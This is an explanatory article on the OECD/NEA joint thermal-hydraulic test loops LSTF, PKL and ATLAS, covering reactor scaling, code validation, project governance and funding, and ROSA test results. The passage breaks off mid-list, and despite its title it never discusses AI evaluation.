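# Shared reactor-accident test loops: the ROSA, PKL and ATLAS projects and what they offer AI evaluation

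## What a thermal-hydraulic test loop is and why countries share one

A thermal-hydraulic test loop, or integral test facility, is a scaled-down copy of a nuclear reactor's cooling system, with electric heaters in place of the nuclear fuel. Engineers can open a hole in a pipe, stop the pumps or disable the safety systems and then measure what the water and steam do, with no risk of releasing radiation. Since 2001, countries have run their joint experiments mainly at the Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF) in Japan, PKL in Germany and ATLAS in South Korea. They organize this work through the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Each joint project is a time-limited agreement in which members share the cost and data of experiments at one host's facility.

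The loops exist because nobody can try out an accident on a working power plant. Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues (2023), in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics applications*, add that experiments at a plant's full size, pressure and power are also impractical. Plants produce some data during start-up tests and the occasional real mishap, but they have few of the instruments researchers want, and their owners keep most of the details private. The safety case for a reactor, the documented argument that it can survive an accident, therefore relies on computer calculations, which engineers have to check against data from elsewhere.

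### The cooling circuit and its accidents

All three loops copy pressurised water reactors, in which water flows through the core at a pressure too high for it to boil. At Tsuruga-2, the Japanese plant on which engineers modelled LSTF, that pressure is 160 bar, about 160 times atmospheric pressure, and the water reaches about 325 °C. The water flows from the core through a wide pipe, the hot leg, into a steam generator, a tall vessel containing more than 3,000 thin U-shaped tubes. Heat passes through the tube walls into separate water at lower pressure, which boils, and the steam drives the turbine. A pump then returns the cooled water to the core through another pipe, the cold leg. Engineers call the circuit through the core the primary side and the boiling side the secondary side. According to lecture notes from Seoul National University, the primary side transfers heat from the fuel to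 the steam generators and contains any radioactive products that escape from the fuel.

In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes through a break in the primary side. The pressure falls, and some of the remaining water flashes into steam. The control rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps giving off heat as the fragments of split atoms decay. This decay heat starts at about 6 or 7 percent of full power and falls to a little over 1 percent within an hour. Tsuruga-2 has a thermal power of 3,423 MW, so even 1 percent is 34 MW, enough to eventually boil the core dry if nothing replaced the water.

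Several emergency systems can replace the lost water. High-pressure pumps work early in the accident and low-pressure pumps work later. Between these stages, accumulators, which are tanks of water under nitrogen pressure, empty into the circuit by themselves once its pressure has dropped far enough. If the water level still sinks below the top of the fuel, the cladding (the metal tube around each fuel rod) heats up and may fail.

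How an accident unfolds depends heavily on the size of the break, which engineers usually state as a percentage of the cold leg's cross-section. Research in the 1970s concentrated on the largest conceivable break, in which a main pipe snaps in two and the circuit empties very quickly. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States began with a small leak, and it turned researchers' attention to small breaks. *Integral Test Facility PKL* (Umminger, Dennhardt and colleagues, 2012), the PKL team's own account, reports that the operators interrupted their large-break series that year to simulate small breaks, including the Three Mile Island sequence. Japan built LSTF in response to the same accident.

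Small breaks are difficult because the leak does not carry off enough heat, so the steam generators must remove the rest, often with the pumps stopped. They can do this through natural circulation. Hot water is lighter than cold water, so it rises from the core to the higher steam generators, gives up its heat and sinks back. As the circuit loses water, a mixture of water and steam circulates instead. With still less water, circulation stops, but steam still rises into the steam generator tubes and condenses on their cooler walls, and the water runs back down to the core. Engineers call this reflux condensation. Early PKL tests showed that decay heat still reaches the steam generators in this state as long as water covers the core.

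### System codes and the experiments behind them

The programs that predict all this are called system codes. An analyst divides the cooling system into a network of small volumes, and the code calculates, moment by moment, how much water, steam, momentum and energy passes between them. Besides the conservation laws, the code needs formulas for such things as the drag of steam on water or the heat transferred from a rod to a boiling film, and those formulas come from experiments. Mascari and colleagues warn that researchers derived most of them from steady flows, often in small pipes and sometimes with fluids other than water, whereas conditions in a plant accident change quickly, at large scale, and involve many effects that interfere with one another.

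Regulators and operators still rely on the results. A typical calculation gives the highest temperature the cladding reaches, and the safety margin is the difference between that temperature and the regulator's limit. Older calculations used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The *Final Integration Report of the OECD/NEA ROSA Project* (NEA, 2013), which covers the first joint project at LSTF, described a shift towards "best estimate" calculations, which aim to be realistic and state their uncertainty. This shift makes experiments more important, because only a comparison with measurements can show how large the uncertainty is.

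Two kinds of experiment supply the measurements. A separate-effect test isolates one process or component, such as the flow of steam through a single pipe, under conditions set by the experimenter. It can often run at or near full size, and it gives code developers the data for an individual formula. An integral test reproduces the whole circuit, so that the break, pumps, steam generators and emergency injection interact as they would in a plant. Its main use is to check whether a code whose individual formulas are accurate also predicts the whole accident accurately.

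A recent ATLAS case shows what such a check involves. Inspectors had found cracks in the nozzles that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel at two units of Korea's Hanbit plant. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), which runs ATLAS, therefore simulated a broken nozzle with the safety injection pumps out of action. *Analysis of CRDM Nozzle Break at the ATLAS Facility* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports calculations of the same test with two system codes, the Korean MARS-KS and the American TRACE. When the space under the lid was modelled as a single volume, the calculated pressure fell too fast and the circuit lost water too quickly, because a single volume cannot represent steam lying above water. Without the experiment, an analyst would have had little reason to suspect this model. With the space split into layers, the calculations closely matched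 the measured pressure and leak rate until steam valves opened on the secondary side as an emergency measure. Neither code reproduced exactly how water collected in and cleared from the low bends of the pipes ahead of the pumps.

A code's results also depend on the choices of the people who set up the calculation, which is known as the "user effect". In 2009 the NEA chose an ATLAS experiment, a break in an emergency injection line, as an international exercise. Choi, Song and Baek of KAERI report that 13 organisations submitted 17 calculations using seven codes. Analysts first made blind predictions, before seeing the measured result, and then did calculations with access to the data. The blind predictions showed a strong user effect, and accuracy improved once analysts could see the data.

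A test loop thus validates codes rather than certifying plants. Mascari and colleagues state that data from an integral facility cannot in general be applied directly to a full-size reactor, and that analysts need a validated code to relate the two. Cho, Choi and colleagues take the same view of both loops in *Counter-Part Test Results of the LSTF SB-CL-18 using the ATLAS*. Loop data are still used in licensing decisions. Choi and colleagues describe more than ten ATLAS tests on the refilling of the core after a large break, which KAERI ran to settle a question that the Korean regulator had raised about the APR1400 reactor design. Korean companies used the data to obtain their licence and to improve their own method of analysis, although the licensing argument itself remained a calculation about the plant.

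Engineers need calculations even to judge whether a loop resembles a given plant closely enough. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used LSTF to study the AP600, a new American design, it had contractors simulate the same accidents in both by computer. The NRC's *Investigation of the applicability and limitations of the ROSA Large-Scale Test Facility* (1992) concluded that LSTF, with few modifications, could reproduce most of the behaviour that engineers expected of the AP600. The exceptions were slow accidents and those in which the plant's cooling loops behave differently from one another.

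### How engineers shrink a reactor

The designers of a scaled-down loop first have to choose its height. The difference in weight between a tall column of cool water and a tall column of hot water drives natural circulation, so a shorter loop has a weaker driving force. The designers of LSTF kept every main elevation the same as in the plant. They also kept the plant's full pressure and used heater rods of the same length, diameter and spacing as real fuel rods. They reduced the loop's size by making it narrower. LSTF has 1,008 heated rods where the plant has 50,952 fuel rods, and its main components hold 1/48 of the plant's volume.

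LSTF has 1/48 of the plant's volume, so it needs 1/48 of the plant's power to give each litre of water the same heat. For a 3,423 MW reactor, that is about 71 MW. LSTF's heaters supply 10 MW, or 14 percent of the scaled full power. The shortfall matters little because nearly all of a loss-of-coolant accident takes place after the control rods have dropped, when the core gives off only decay heat. Once the plant's power would have fallen below 14 percent, the heaters can match it exactly at scale. An experiment at the full 71 MW would cost much more and add only the opening seconds.

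The compromise affects the conditions at the start of a test. The operators hold the loop steady at 10 MW and run the pumps at about 14 percent of the scaled flow, so that the water temperature rises as much across the core as it does in the plant. The steam generators have enough tube surface for a much higher power and would remove too much heat. To slow the heat transfer, the operators raise the pressure on the secondary side from the plant's 61 bar to about 74 bar, which makes the water there hotter.

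Experimenters can fit a break unit at any of 19 places on the circuit, with an orifice or nozzle that sets the size of the hole. Once the simulated accident begins, a computer runs the heaters, pumps and valves through the planned sequence while about 1,900 instrument channels record temperatures, pressures, water levels and flows. If the rods get too hot, a protection system cuts the power, so the experimenters can run a test close to the point of core damage without wrecking the loop.

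ATLAS follows different rules because KAERI built it at half height. Jeong and colleagues list the scaling laws that give its ratios. Let *L* be the loop's height divided by the plant's, and *A* the same ratio for the cross-sectional area of the water flow. For ATLAS, *L* is 1/2, and *A* is 1/144 because its main pipes are 1/12 as wide as the plant's.

- **Volume** is height times area: *L* × *A* = 1/2 × 1/144 = 1/288.
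- **Velocity** goes with the square root of height. Halving the height halves the pull of natural circulation, while friction grows with the square of velocity, so the flow settles at √*L* = 1/√2, or about 0.71 of the plant's velocity.
- **Time** is distance divided by velocity: *L* / √*L* = √*L*, again about 0.71. An event that comes 1,000 seconds into the plant's accident comes after about 707 seconds in ATLAS.
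- **Flow rate** is area times velocity: 1/144 × 1/√2 = 1/203.6.
- **Power** has to match the flow rate if the water is to warm up by the same number of degrees in the core, so its ratio is 1/203.6 too.

The APR1400, the Korean design that ATLAS copies, has a thermal power of 3,983 MW, which becomes about 19.6 MW when divided by ATLAS's power scaling factor of 203.6. Cho and colleagues used 1.56 MW of heating in 2010, or 8 percent of the scaled power. Jeong and colleagues put the present maximum at 1.96 MW, or 10 percent, while Choi and colleagues give 2.1 MW for the same 10 percent. Because volume is divided by 288 and power only by 203.6, each litre of water in ATLAS receives about 1.4 times as much heat as a litre in the plant, which fits with events that run 1.4 times as fast. The size of the break has to be scaled with the flow rate rather than with the pipes, because water escapes from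 a hole at the same speed in both systems when the pressure is the same.

For a full-height loop such as LSTF, *L* = 1 in the same formulas. Velocity and time therefore match the plant, and power is scaled down by the same factor as volume.

KAERI's engineers debated the height at length, according to Choi and colleagues. The main argument for half height is that a full-height loop with 1/288 of the plant's volume would have pipes and vessels only 1/17 as wide as the real ones, too thin for water and steam to swirl and separate across them as they do in a reactor. A half-height loop with the same volume can have pipes and vessels 1/12 as wide. LSTF's designers faced the same problem and merged the plant's four cooling loops into two thicker ones. Every such choice distorts something, and running the same accident in loops of different scale is the main way to find out how much the distortion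 matters.

Like its reference plant, PKL has four cooling loops. It is built at full height, and the published figures agree that its volume is 1/145 of the plant's. They differ slightly on the pressure limit for the primary side, which is 45 bar according to Umminger and colleagues but 50 bar according to both Framatome (2025), which owns PKL, and the database entry in NEA's *PKL-III (IET facility)*. Either figure is less than a third of the pressure in a working plant.

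The PKL team works around this limit in several ways. Some accidents, such as a loss of cooling while a plant is shut down, happen at low pressure anyway. In many small breaks the important events come late, so the team uses a code to calculate the state of the plant when its pressure reaches 45 bar and starts the experiment from there. When the important events happen at high pressure, the team runs them at low pressure and extrapolates, with help from codes or from full-pressure loops such as LSTF. Umminger and colleagues cite a scaling study in which the relevant properties of water and steam changed little between 40 and 80 bar. They regard most low-pressure results as a sound qualitative guide to how a plant behaves, but use codes for quantitative results.

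| | LSTF | PKL | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), Tokai-mura | Framatome, Erlangen | KAERI, Daejeon |
| Reference plant | Tsuruga-2, Japan | Philippsburg 2, Germany | APR1400, Korea |
| Cooling loops (test loop / plant) | 2 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 |
| Height | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| Volume | 1/48 | 1/145 | 1/288 |
| Speed of events | as in the plant | as in the plant | about 1.4 times faster |
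| Primary pressure | full (160 bar) | up to 45 or 50 bar | full |
| Heater power | 10 MW | 2.5 MW | 1.96 MW |
| Share of scaled full power | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Measuring points | about 1,900 | about 1,500 | about 1,600 |
| In operation since | 1985 | 1977 | 2006 |

### Why countries began to share

Each of these loops began as a national project. The German research ministry supported PKL's construction, the Korean government's nuclear research programme paid for much of ATLAS, and JAEA's predecessor built LSTF for its own safety programme. By the late 1990s, many such facilities were under threat as research budgets shrank, and owners were closing installations that no one was likely to build again.

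In 1997 the NEA's Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations set up a group of senior experts, SESAR/FAP, to work out how member countries could keep their expertise and experimental facilities. The group had to identify the facilities and programmes that faced closure in the near future and select those that would benefit member countries most if they continued as OECD projects. According to NEA (2001), which summarises the group's findings, the NEA had already published a survey of existing and planned facilities and a paper on the growing need for collaboration. The full report, NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research in OECD Countries*, recommended that the vital facilities keep operating in an international framework, either as joint projects or as centres of excellence.

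The committee acted on the advice. Its first thermal-hydraulic project, SETH, used PKL and the Swiss facility PANDA, and a separate PKL project followed. According to a later report on research facilities (NEA, 2007), the projects were meant to produce information on the safety of operating reactors "while at the same time preserving key facilities and programmes". In a 2012 review of three decades of joint projects, NEA also argued that safety decisions have a firmer technical basis when countries assess the data and the codes together.

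LSTF joined later and for a different reason. The expert group rated it an excellent facility, but in the late 1990s it was busy with Japanese research and was not at risk of closing. In the early 2000s, JAEA decided to propose an international project so that member countries could make fuller use of the loop. The resulting ROSA project began in April 2005 with participants from 14 countries. The ATLAS project followed in April 2014, with 15 countries signed up.

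Germany, Japan and Korea have all hosted projects, but hosting does not rotate on a schedule. An owner proposes a project at its own loop, interested countries join, and the agreement runs for a fixed number of years, after which the owner may propose another. Projects at different loops have often overlapped: PKL was in the middle of its own international programme while the ROSA tests were going on in Japan. A country that has finished hosting may also take part in projects elsewhere as an ordinary member. NEA's *Inside JAEA's LSTF*, written after a visit to the loop in December 2025, records that Japan went on to take part in the PKL and ATLAS projects and in two newer ones, ETHARINUS and SYSTHER, after its own had ended.

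## How a joint project chooses its tests, pays for them and releases the data

In September 2016 KAERI offered other countries a second phase of its ATLAS project, and in November 2017 the members held their first meeting in Paris. The steps in between follow a procedure that NEA developed from its project at the Halden research reactor in Norway, which began in 1958. NEA wrote guidelines for the procedure in 2002, which led to a standard form of agreement.

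The host, which NEA documents call the operating agent, owns the loop and runs the tests. Each member has a representative on the Management Board, which decides the programme and the budget. A Programme Review Group of the members' technical experts advises the Board. The NEA secretariat drafts the agreement, organises the meetings and handles the members' payments.

### From proposal to signed agreement

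According to NEA's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012), the organisation that runs a facility normally initiates a project, and its country brings a first proposal to NEA's Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations. If the committee endorses it, NEA calls a meeting of experts, who comment on the technical plan and give an early indication of which countries might join. One of the committee's working groups also reviews the proposal. For ATLAS-2, KAERI went to the working group in September 2016 and to the full committee in December (Kang, Kim and colleagues, *Major Outcomes of the Second Phase of OECD-ATLAS International Joint Project*, 2020). The NEA secretariat then drafts the agreement, the host supplies a detailed technical annex, and NEA formally invites countries to take part.

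NEA regards finding enough paying members as a critical step. The host has to convince prospective members that the safety question matters to several countries and that its facility is the best place to study it. In January 2023, about 450 experts from 59 countries reviewed the joint projects in a week of online seminars. In its summary of the seminars, NEA (2024) concluded that regulators, research bodies and companies all need to be involved very early to get the most out of a project.

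Sounding out partners can take a long time, as it did for the Lower Head Failure project in the United States. The lower head is the bowl-shaped bottom of the reactor vessel, where molten fuel would collect in a severe accident. Sandia National Laboratories heated scaled-down models of it under pressure to find out when and how they would rupture. In December 1997 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to continue these tests only if the OECD supported them. Experts from interested countries met in May 1998, and the NEA committee gave its approval in June. NRC staff expected to complete the formalities that autumn, but the agreement was still a draft in March 1999 (Travers, 1999, *NRC Participation in OECD Cooperative Project on Reactor Vessel Lower Head Failure*). By then the NRC had committed money to Sandia to keep the facility and the project active.

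### Settling the test matrix

The technical annex contains an outline test matrix. The matrix for the Lower Head Failure project listed five tests, most of which changed one condition at a time. Sandia would run the first at a pressure of 5 megapascals, about 50 times atmospheric pressure, and the second at 2 megapascals. In the third, the pressure would start low and jump suddenly when the vessel was close to rupture, as it might if an operator added water. The fourth would repeat the second on a model with welds or with openings for instruments and pipes, and the fifth would use a wall thinned to imitate the effect of melting. The matrix was a preliminary proposal, and the members' committee had the final decision on the tests.

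In the ROSA project at the Japanese loop, the members' committees discussed each test's content and defined its initial and boundary conditions. Initial conditions include the pressure, temperatures and water levels when the accident begins. Boundary conditions include the size of the break, which safety systems fail and when operators step in. Before every ROSA experiment, analysts also ran calculations to find the conditions that would best serve its purpose. These calculations can show, for example, that a planned break is too small to uncover the core, or that the heater rods would get so hot that the protection system would end the test early.

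The Programme Review Group discusses these specifications, and the Management Board makes the decision. In ATLAS-2 the two bodies met together for two or three days at a time, twice a year in 2018 and 2019 and once by video in 2020.

The Board can also change a project after it has started. When the complex experiments at the Swiss facility PANDA ran late, the board of the SETH project extended the schedule to the end of 2006. Members of a project at PSB-VVER, a Russian test loop, revised the rest of their test matrix after three tests. Several projects have deliberately left some tests to be chosen later. ROSA had two such tests, and the PKL-2 members chose their last two after seeing the results of the earlier ones.

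NEA presents this flexibility as an attraction of joint projects, because members can modify and add to the host's programme throughout. The host still has a strong influence on what they discuss. It chooses the loop, writes the technical annex and, at least under the Lower Head Failure agreement, drafts each year's programme of work. Its staff also know best what the loop can do. A member that wants a test the loop cannot run, such as one at full pressure in PKL, has to look for another project. At an NEA workshop in Paris, staff said members could gain more say by joining a "core group" that helps to define and carry out the programme. Some joint projects already had such groups, according to NEA (2019).

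### Votes, ownership and withdrawal

The Lower Head Failure draft and NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* (FIDES-II) illustrate the contract rules. Under FIDES-II, members test nuclear fuel and materials in several research reactors. The agreements for the three test loops may differ in detail. The Management Board was called the Project Committee in the Lower Head Failure project and is called the Governing Board in FIDES-II.

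| | Lower Head Failure (draft of 1999) | FIDES-II (in force since October 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual way of deciding | Mutual agreement | Consensus: no member objects within the time allowed |
| If members cannot agree | Two-thirds of the votes cast, with one vote per member | Approval by members who contribute at least two-thirds of the money |
| Contributions in kind | The cost of providing the facility counts towards the host's share, apart from its share of the cost of building new apparatus | Members may contribute in kind as well as in money, with the board's approval |
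| Use of results | Members may publish with the committee's prior approval | The members running an experimental programme own its results jointly; other members may use them for internal research and development |
| Late entry | Needs unanimous consent; the newcomer accepts all obligations, including payment | Needs unanimous consent; the board may add conditions |
| Withdrawal | Written notice six months before the start of a financial year | Six months' notice; the member keeps access to results produced up to then |
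| Breach of obligations | Membership ends if the member has not put matters right within 60 days of a notice | The same |

The voting rules give small contributors very different amounts of power. The Lower Head Failure draft had eight signatories, so a contested decision needed six votes if everyone voted. The United States was to pay 53 percent of the cost and the Czech institute 0.3 percent, but each had one vote. The Czech, Finnish and Swedish members could have blocked a proposal together, although their combined share was 3.4 percent. If the FIDES-II rule had applied and every contribution had counted as money, the United States could have blocked any decision alone, as could Germany and France together, but the small members could not have.

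Under either rule, the host needs some protection because it is responsible for the facility. The Lower Head Failure draft required the NRC's agreement to any decision that might affect the safety of tests, operations or staff. It also made the NRC liable for claims arising from the project, subject to federal law, and let the agency keep the equipment it had acquired for the project unless the members agreed otherwise.

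The withdrawal rules put some of the financial risk on the programme. When a member left the Lower Head Failure project, the others did not have to pay more unless they all agreed to, so they might have had to cut the work. FIDES-II has a similar weakness, because a member must withdraw if its government stops funding its participation and it cannot find the money elsewhere.

### Who pays

NEA reports that the host country typically pays 50 percent of the programme's cost. In PKL-2 the German parties paid half of a budget of about EUR 1 million a year. The members divide the rest, sometimes very unequally. For the Lower Head Failure project, Germany was to pay USD 409,000, France USD 258,000 and the Czech Republic USD 6,000.

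The host's own share can also grow while it looks for partners. In August 1998 NRC staff expected to pay USD 600,000 of a USD 2 million total. By March 1999 the total had fallen to USD 1.875 million, but the American share had risen to USD 1 million, and the NRC was asking the US Department of Energy to join. Only USD 708,000 of the new total was for the five experiments themselves. The rest was USD 655,000 for new apparatus, USD 414,000 for analysis and reporting, USD 63,000 for measuring the steel's properties and USD 35,000 for NEA's secretarial services.

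NEA safety projects up to 2011 lasted four years on average, cost about EUR 4 million and had 15 participating organisations, of which seven were safety organisations, six were research organisations and two came from industry. NEA left three unusual projects, including Halden, out of these averages.

The projects at the three loops are close to this average. In the table below, the PKL and ROSA budgets come from NEA's 2012 review, the ATLAS-2 figure from Kang and colleagues, and the dates of later phases from NEA's online list, *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects*.

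| Phase | Dates | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| SETH, the part at PKL | April 2001 – June 2005 | USD 4.7 million, shared with PANDA |
| PKL | January 2004 – May 2007 | USD 1.2 million a year |
| PKL-2 | April 2008 – December 2011 | about EUR 1 million a year |
| PKL-3 | 2012–2016 | – |
| PKL-4 | 2016–2020 | – |
| ROSA | April 2005 – March 2009 | USD 1 million a year |
| ROSA-2 | April 2009 – October 2012 | about USD 1 million a year |
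| ATLAS | 2014–2017 | – |
| ATLAS-2 | October 2017 – December 2020 | EUR 3.0 million |
| ATLAS-3 | 2021–2024 | – |
| ATLAS-4 | four years | EUR 4.6 million |

ROSA-2 should have ended in March 2012, but the members extended it by seven months after the earthquake of March 2011.

ATLAS-4 has EUR 4.6 million for ten tests, or EUR 460,000 a test. If its 20 partners split the cost evenly, each would pay EUR 230,000 over the four years, or EUR 57,500 a year. The same calculation for ATLAS-2, with eight tests and 18 organisations, gives EUR 375,000 a test and about EUR 51,000 a year for each organisation.

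An even split is unlikely, however, because the host country usually pays much more than the others. Four of the 18 organisations in ATLAS-2 were Korean. If four of the 20 in ATLAS-4 were also Korean, and Korea paid half, the 16 foreign partners would pay an average of about EUR 36,000 a year each. Some members contribute in kind, as JAEA did in ATLAS-2.

These sums leave out the largest cost, the loop itself. Korea had already built ATLAS and trained its staff, and it has to maintain both between projects. An earlier NEA project cost much more per experiment. From 1983 to 1989, ten countries ran eight experiments at LOFT, an American test facility with a real nuclear core, on a budget of about USD 100 million, or about USD 12.5 million an experiment before adjusting for inflation.

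Under both the Lower Head Failure and FIDES-II agreements, members pay their own costs of taking part on top of their contributions. In FIDES-II, these costs include staff time and travel. Half a year of one engineer's work could easily cost as much as the annual fee. A country that pays the fee but has nobody to analyse the data will get much less from a project than one that also funds a team.

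### Predictions, tests and reports

Once the Board has approved a test, members can calculate its outcome in advance. For a blind prediction, the organisers give analysts a description of the loop, the starting conditions and the planned sequence of events, but withhold the measurements. An analyst who has seen the measurements can adjust a model until it fits them, and a good match is then weak evidence of how the code would perform for an accident nobody has measured.

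Analysts can predict a test before it is run, or afterwards but before the data are released. Members of the PSB-VVER project predicted their fourth test, a leak from the primary to the secondary side, before the Russian team ran it. Analysts who predict this early have to rely on the planned conditions, which the operators may not achieve exactly. If they wait until after the test, the organisers can give them the conditions the loop actually reached, which makes an error in the prediction easier to trace to the code or to the analyst's choices.

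Blind prediction is optional in a joint project. NEA argues that taking part should naturally lead members to run calculations before and after each test, with the codes they normally use for safety analysis. It notes that "some or all" members do this kind of work, so the effort varies. In ATLAS-2, members analysed the tests with at least six codes.

A joint project may not complete every test it plans. The last test planned for PSB-VVER was to simulate a main pipe break at full power. The team managed a preliminary run at 10 percent power in January 2008, but several attempts at full power failed. The members closed the project at the end of that year, on the understanding that they would receive the data if the team ever completed the test.

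After a successful test, the host reports in stages. The Lower Head Failure agreement set deadlines for each:

- **Two weeks after the test:** a "quick-look" report with the conditions, the measurements taken, general observations and any consequences for the remaining tests.
- **Eight weeks after the test:** a data report with the checked measurements and a first interpretation.
- **Three months after the last test:** a draft final report, which the host completes within a month of receiving the members' comments.

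KAERI followed a similar pattern in ATLAS-2. It sent out a quick-look report and a test report for each of the eight tests, and gave members software for displaying the data and a server for downloading it. A final report then brings the results together. In December 2020, the last month of ATLAS-2, members were still reviewing that project's final report, and KAERI had sent a summary to the NEA committee for approval. JAEA published its final report on ROSA in September 2010, 18 months after the project ended.

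Members may interpret the data as they see fit, and the reports do not determine how each country will use the results. NEA expects the host to offer a first interpretation even when it is not formally required to.

### Releasing the data

During a project, the results belong to the members. Under OECD rules, they become available to all NEA member countries within three years of the project's end. The host or the members deposit the data with the NEA Data Bank, which sends them out on request. Applicants must be professionally affiliated with an organisation in an NEA member country, so the data are not open to the public.

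The three-year period before data are released starts at the end of the project rather than after each test. ATLAS-2 finished in December 2020, so its data were due for release by the end of 2023, and outsiders could have waited five years or more for the results of a test from 2018. The wait can be longer under the FIDES-II agreement, which keeps results confidential until October 2031, nine years after it took effect, unless the board sets another period.

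Some delay in releasing the data is justified because members would have less reason to pay if everyone received it at once, and the host needs time to check the measurements. Members can still release part of the data early, as several projects have done to let more analysts test their codes against an experiment. The NEA committee encourages this.

Data can also lose their value if nobody documents them properly. The NEA (2024) wants the packages to contain raw and processed data with technical reports that explain them, and it asks project partners to plan for preservation from the beginning. Preservation is hardest for old projects, and the NEA has had to make a substantial effort to collect the data from 65 years of work at Halden. FIDES-II members receive results "as is", with no guarantee of accuracy or completeness.

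### What NEA has learned

The NEA's main concern is funding. In its 2024 summary, it reported that some government organisations pay for most of its joint safety projects and do not expect to be able to afford more. It proposed recruiting more companies and countries. Companies have an interest in research that would make licensing easier, but their involvement raises questions about conflicts of interest and about what data they would disclose. Export controls can stop some countries from joining, though organisations from China and the United Arab Emirates, which are outside the OECD, took part in ATLAS-2. Kim reports in *Research on Response Methods Led by Korea for Fukushima Nuclear Accident* that twelve countries met in April 2021 to discuss the research for ATLAS-3.

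By 2011, 23 countries had joined at least one NEA safety project, but only ten had hosted one. Countries that never host save the cost of a facility but depend on others to keep one open. A joint project may be too small or too short to keep its facility open. NEA concluded that the LOFT project had made good use of the American facility but had found no way to preserve it. In 2024, NEA called for long-term international funding for research facilities and noted that most of the risk of losing them was financial.

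In 2012 NEA wrote that experiments are often an essential part of resolving a safety issue but "seldom the final word". It considers joint projects mostly useful for medium-term and long-term questions, because each one takes several years to prepare, run and report.

Countries also have little opportunity to compare a host's proposed research questions with the alternatives. Experts at the 2023 seminars discussed a research roadmap that would rank needs across all the main areas of safety. FIDES-II already works somewhat in this way. Its members approved a strategic plan in April 2023 and discussed proposals from several hosts that October. A technical group then reviewed the final versions, and the Governing Board chose the programme. NEA has recommended considering a similar framework for other fields and regards thermal-hydraulics as a priority.

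## ROSA and ROSA-2 at Japan's Large Scale Test Facility, 2005–2013

JAEA and its predecessor had run more than 180 experiments at the Large Scale Test Facility before the first ROSA project began. ROSA, short for Rig of Safety Assessment, is the Japanese research programme that built the loop. One experiment, a 5 percent cold-leg break, became an international exercise for code analysts. Another reproduced a steam generator tube rupture at Japan's Mihama-2 plant. JAEA offered the loop to other countries because it could now measure such accidents in much finer detail.

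The older instruments suited one-dimensional codes, which treat conditions as uniform across the width of a pipe. According to NEA, the flows in the loop often did not fit that assumption. For example, neighbouring tubes in the same steam generator could carry water in opposite directions, and the early measurements were sometimes too sparse to describe this. Meanwhile, developers were adding three-dimensional models to their codes, and some analysts had turned to computational fluid dynamics, which calculates the flow at every point of a very fine grid. JAEA used 130,000 to 210,000 grid points to calculate the temperatures in a cold leg, and it needed many more thermometers to check the result.

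For the project, JAEA fitted 144 thermocouples (electrical thermometers) in the cold legs and the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap inside the vessel wall through which water flows down towards the core. Video probes behind sapphire windows filmed the water in the cold legs. To measure very slow gas flows, JAEA's engineers placed thin wires one behind another in the hot leg and heated the first with a short electrical pulse. They calculated the gas's speed from the time the warmed gas took to reach the next wire.

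Another new device detected gas from the accumulators. In one test, JAEA pressurised these tanks with air instead of nitrogen so that an oxygen sensor could show how much gas had reached the steam generators. JAEA also attached two new pipes to the loop for separate-effect tests, and used the loop as the boiler for those tests.

### Twelve tests on six subjects

The members agreed on six subjects and divided 12 tests among them.

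| Subject | Tests | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cold emergency water in hot pipes | 1-1: steady natural circulation; 1-2: 1% break in the hot leg | Does the cold water mix with the hot water, or does it reach the vessel wall as a cold stream? |
| 2. Water hammer | 2: a series of seven runs in a separate pipe | At what pressures does collapsing steam cause violent shocks, and how strong are they? |
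| 3. Failure to shut down the reactor | 3-1: 1% cold-leg break; 3-2: loss of the steam generators' normal water supply | Can natural circulation cool a core that is still producing high power? |
| 4. Very hot steam in a severe accident | 4-1: argon in place of steam; 4-2: steam | How does the steam carry heat from a damaged core to the steam generators? |
| 5. Cooling through the steam generators | 5-1: 0.5% cold-leg break, no gas from the accumulators; 5-2: the same with gas | Does this form of accident management still work at low pressure and with gas in the tubes? |
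| 6. Open subject | 6-1: 1.9% break at the top of the vessel; 6-2: 0.1% break at the bottom; 6-3: steam condensing on emergency water after a large break | Members' own questions |

The first subject concerns ageing plants, where years of neutron exposure have made the steel of the reactor vessel more brittle and a sudden stream of cold water could make an existing crack grow. In both tests, the cold water formed a layer along the bottom of the cold legs. While water was circulating and the downcomer was full to above the cold legs, the cold stream ran down the vessel wall. When circulation almost stopped or the water level fell, the stream ran down the opposite side of the downcomer, along the structure that surrounds the core.

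Water hammer occurs when steam meets much colder water and condenses so fast that the surrounding water slams into the space it leaves. Earlier studies concentrated on low pressures, at which steam shrinks most. At high pressure the steam is denser and shrinks less, but it is also hotter, and the larger temperature difference speeds up condensation. JAEA found that the average shock was strongest at a system pressure of about 10 bar. Shocks still occurred at 70 bar, and at least one exceeded 100 bar.

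In the tests without a shutdown, natural circulation cooled the core for a fairly long time despite the high power. In Test 3-2, the heaters ran at 7.4 percent of scaled full power for more than seven hours before the protection system reduced the power. Some rods overheated briefly while the water level was still above the core, probably because so much steam formed on their surfaces that it kept the water away. Covering the core with water may therefore not be enough to cool it at high power.

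The fourth subject was accidents in which the core has already overheated. Hot steam can then reach the steam generators and weaken their tubes. If a tube breaks, radioactive material can escape without passing through the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. In the tests, hot gas flowed out along the top of the hot leg while cooler gas returned along the bottom, at speeds of no more than about 0.3 metres a second.

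Tests 5-1 and 5-2 examined a standard measure for managing accidents in which the high-pressure injection pumps fail. Operators open valves on the secondary side of the steam generators, so that the water there boils off and cools. Steam from the core then condenses faster inside the tubes, and the primary pressure falls until the accumulators and then the low-pressure pumps can inject water. JAEA opened the valves ten minutes after the signal that starts emergency injection, and the core did not overheat in either test. Gas from the accumulators slowed the fall in pressure and emptied some of the tubes, but natural circulation continued in the others.

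### How members filled the open subject

The members discussed four candidates for the sixth subject:

- a small break at the top of the reactor vessel
- a small break at the bottom of the vessel
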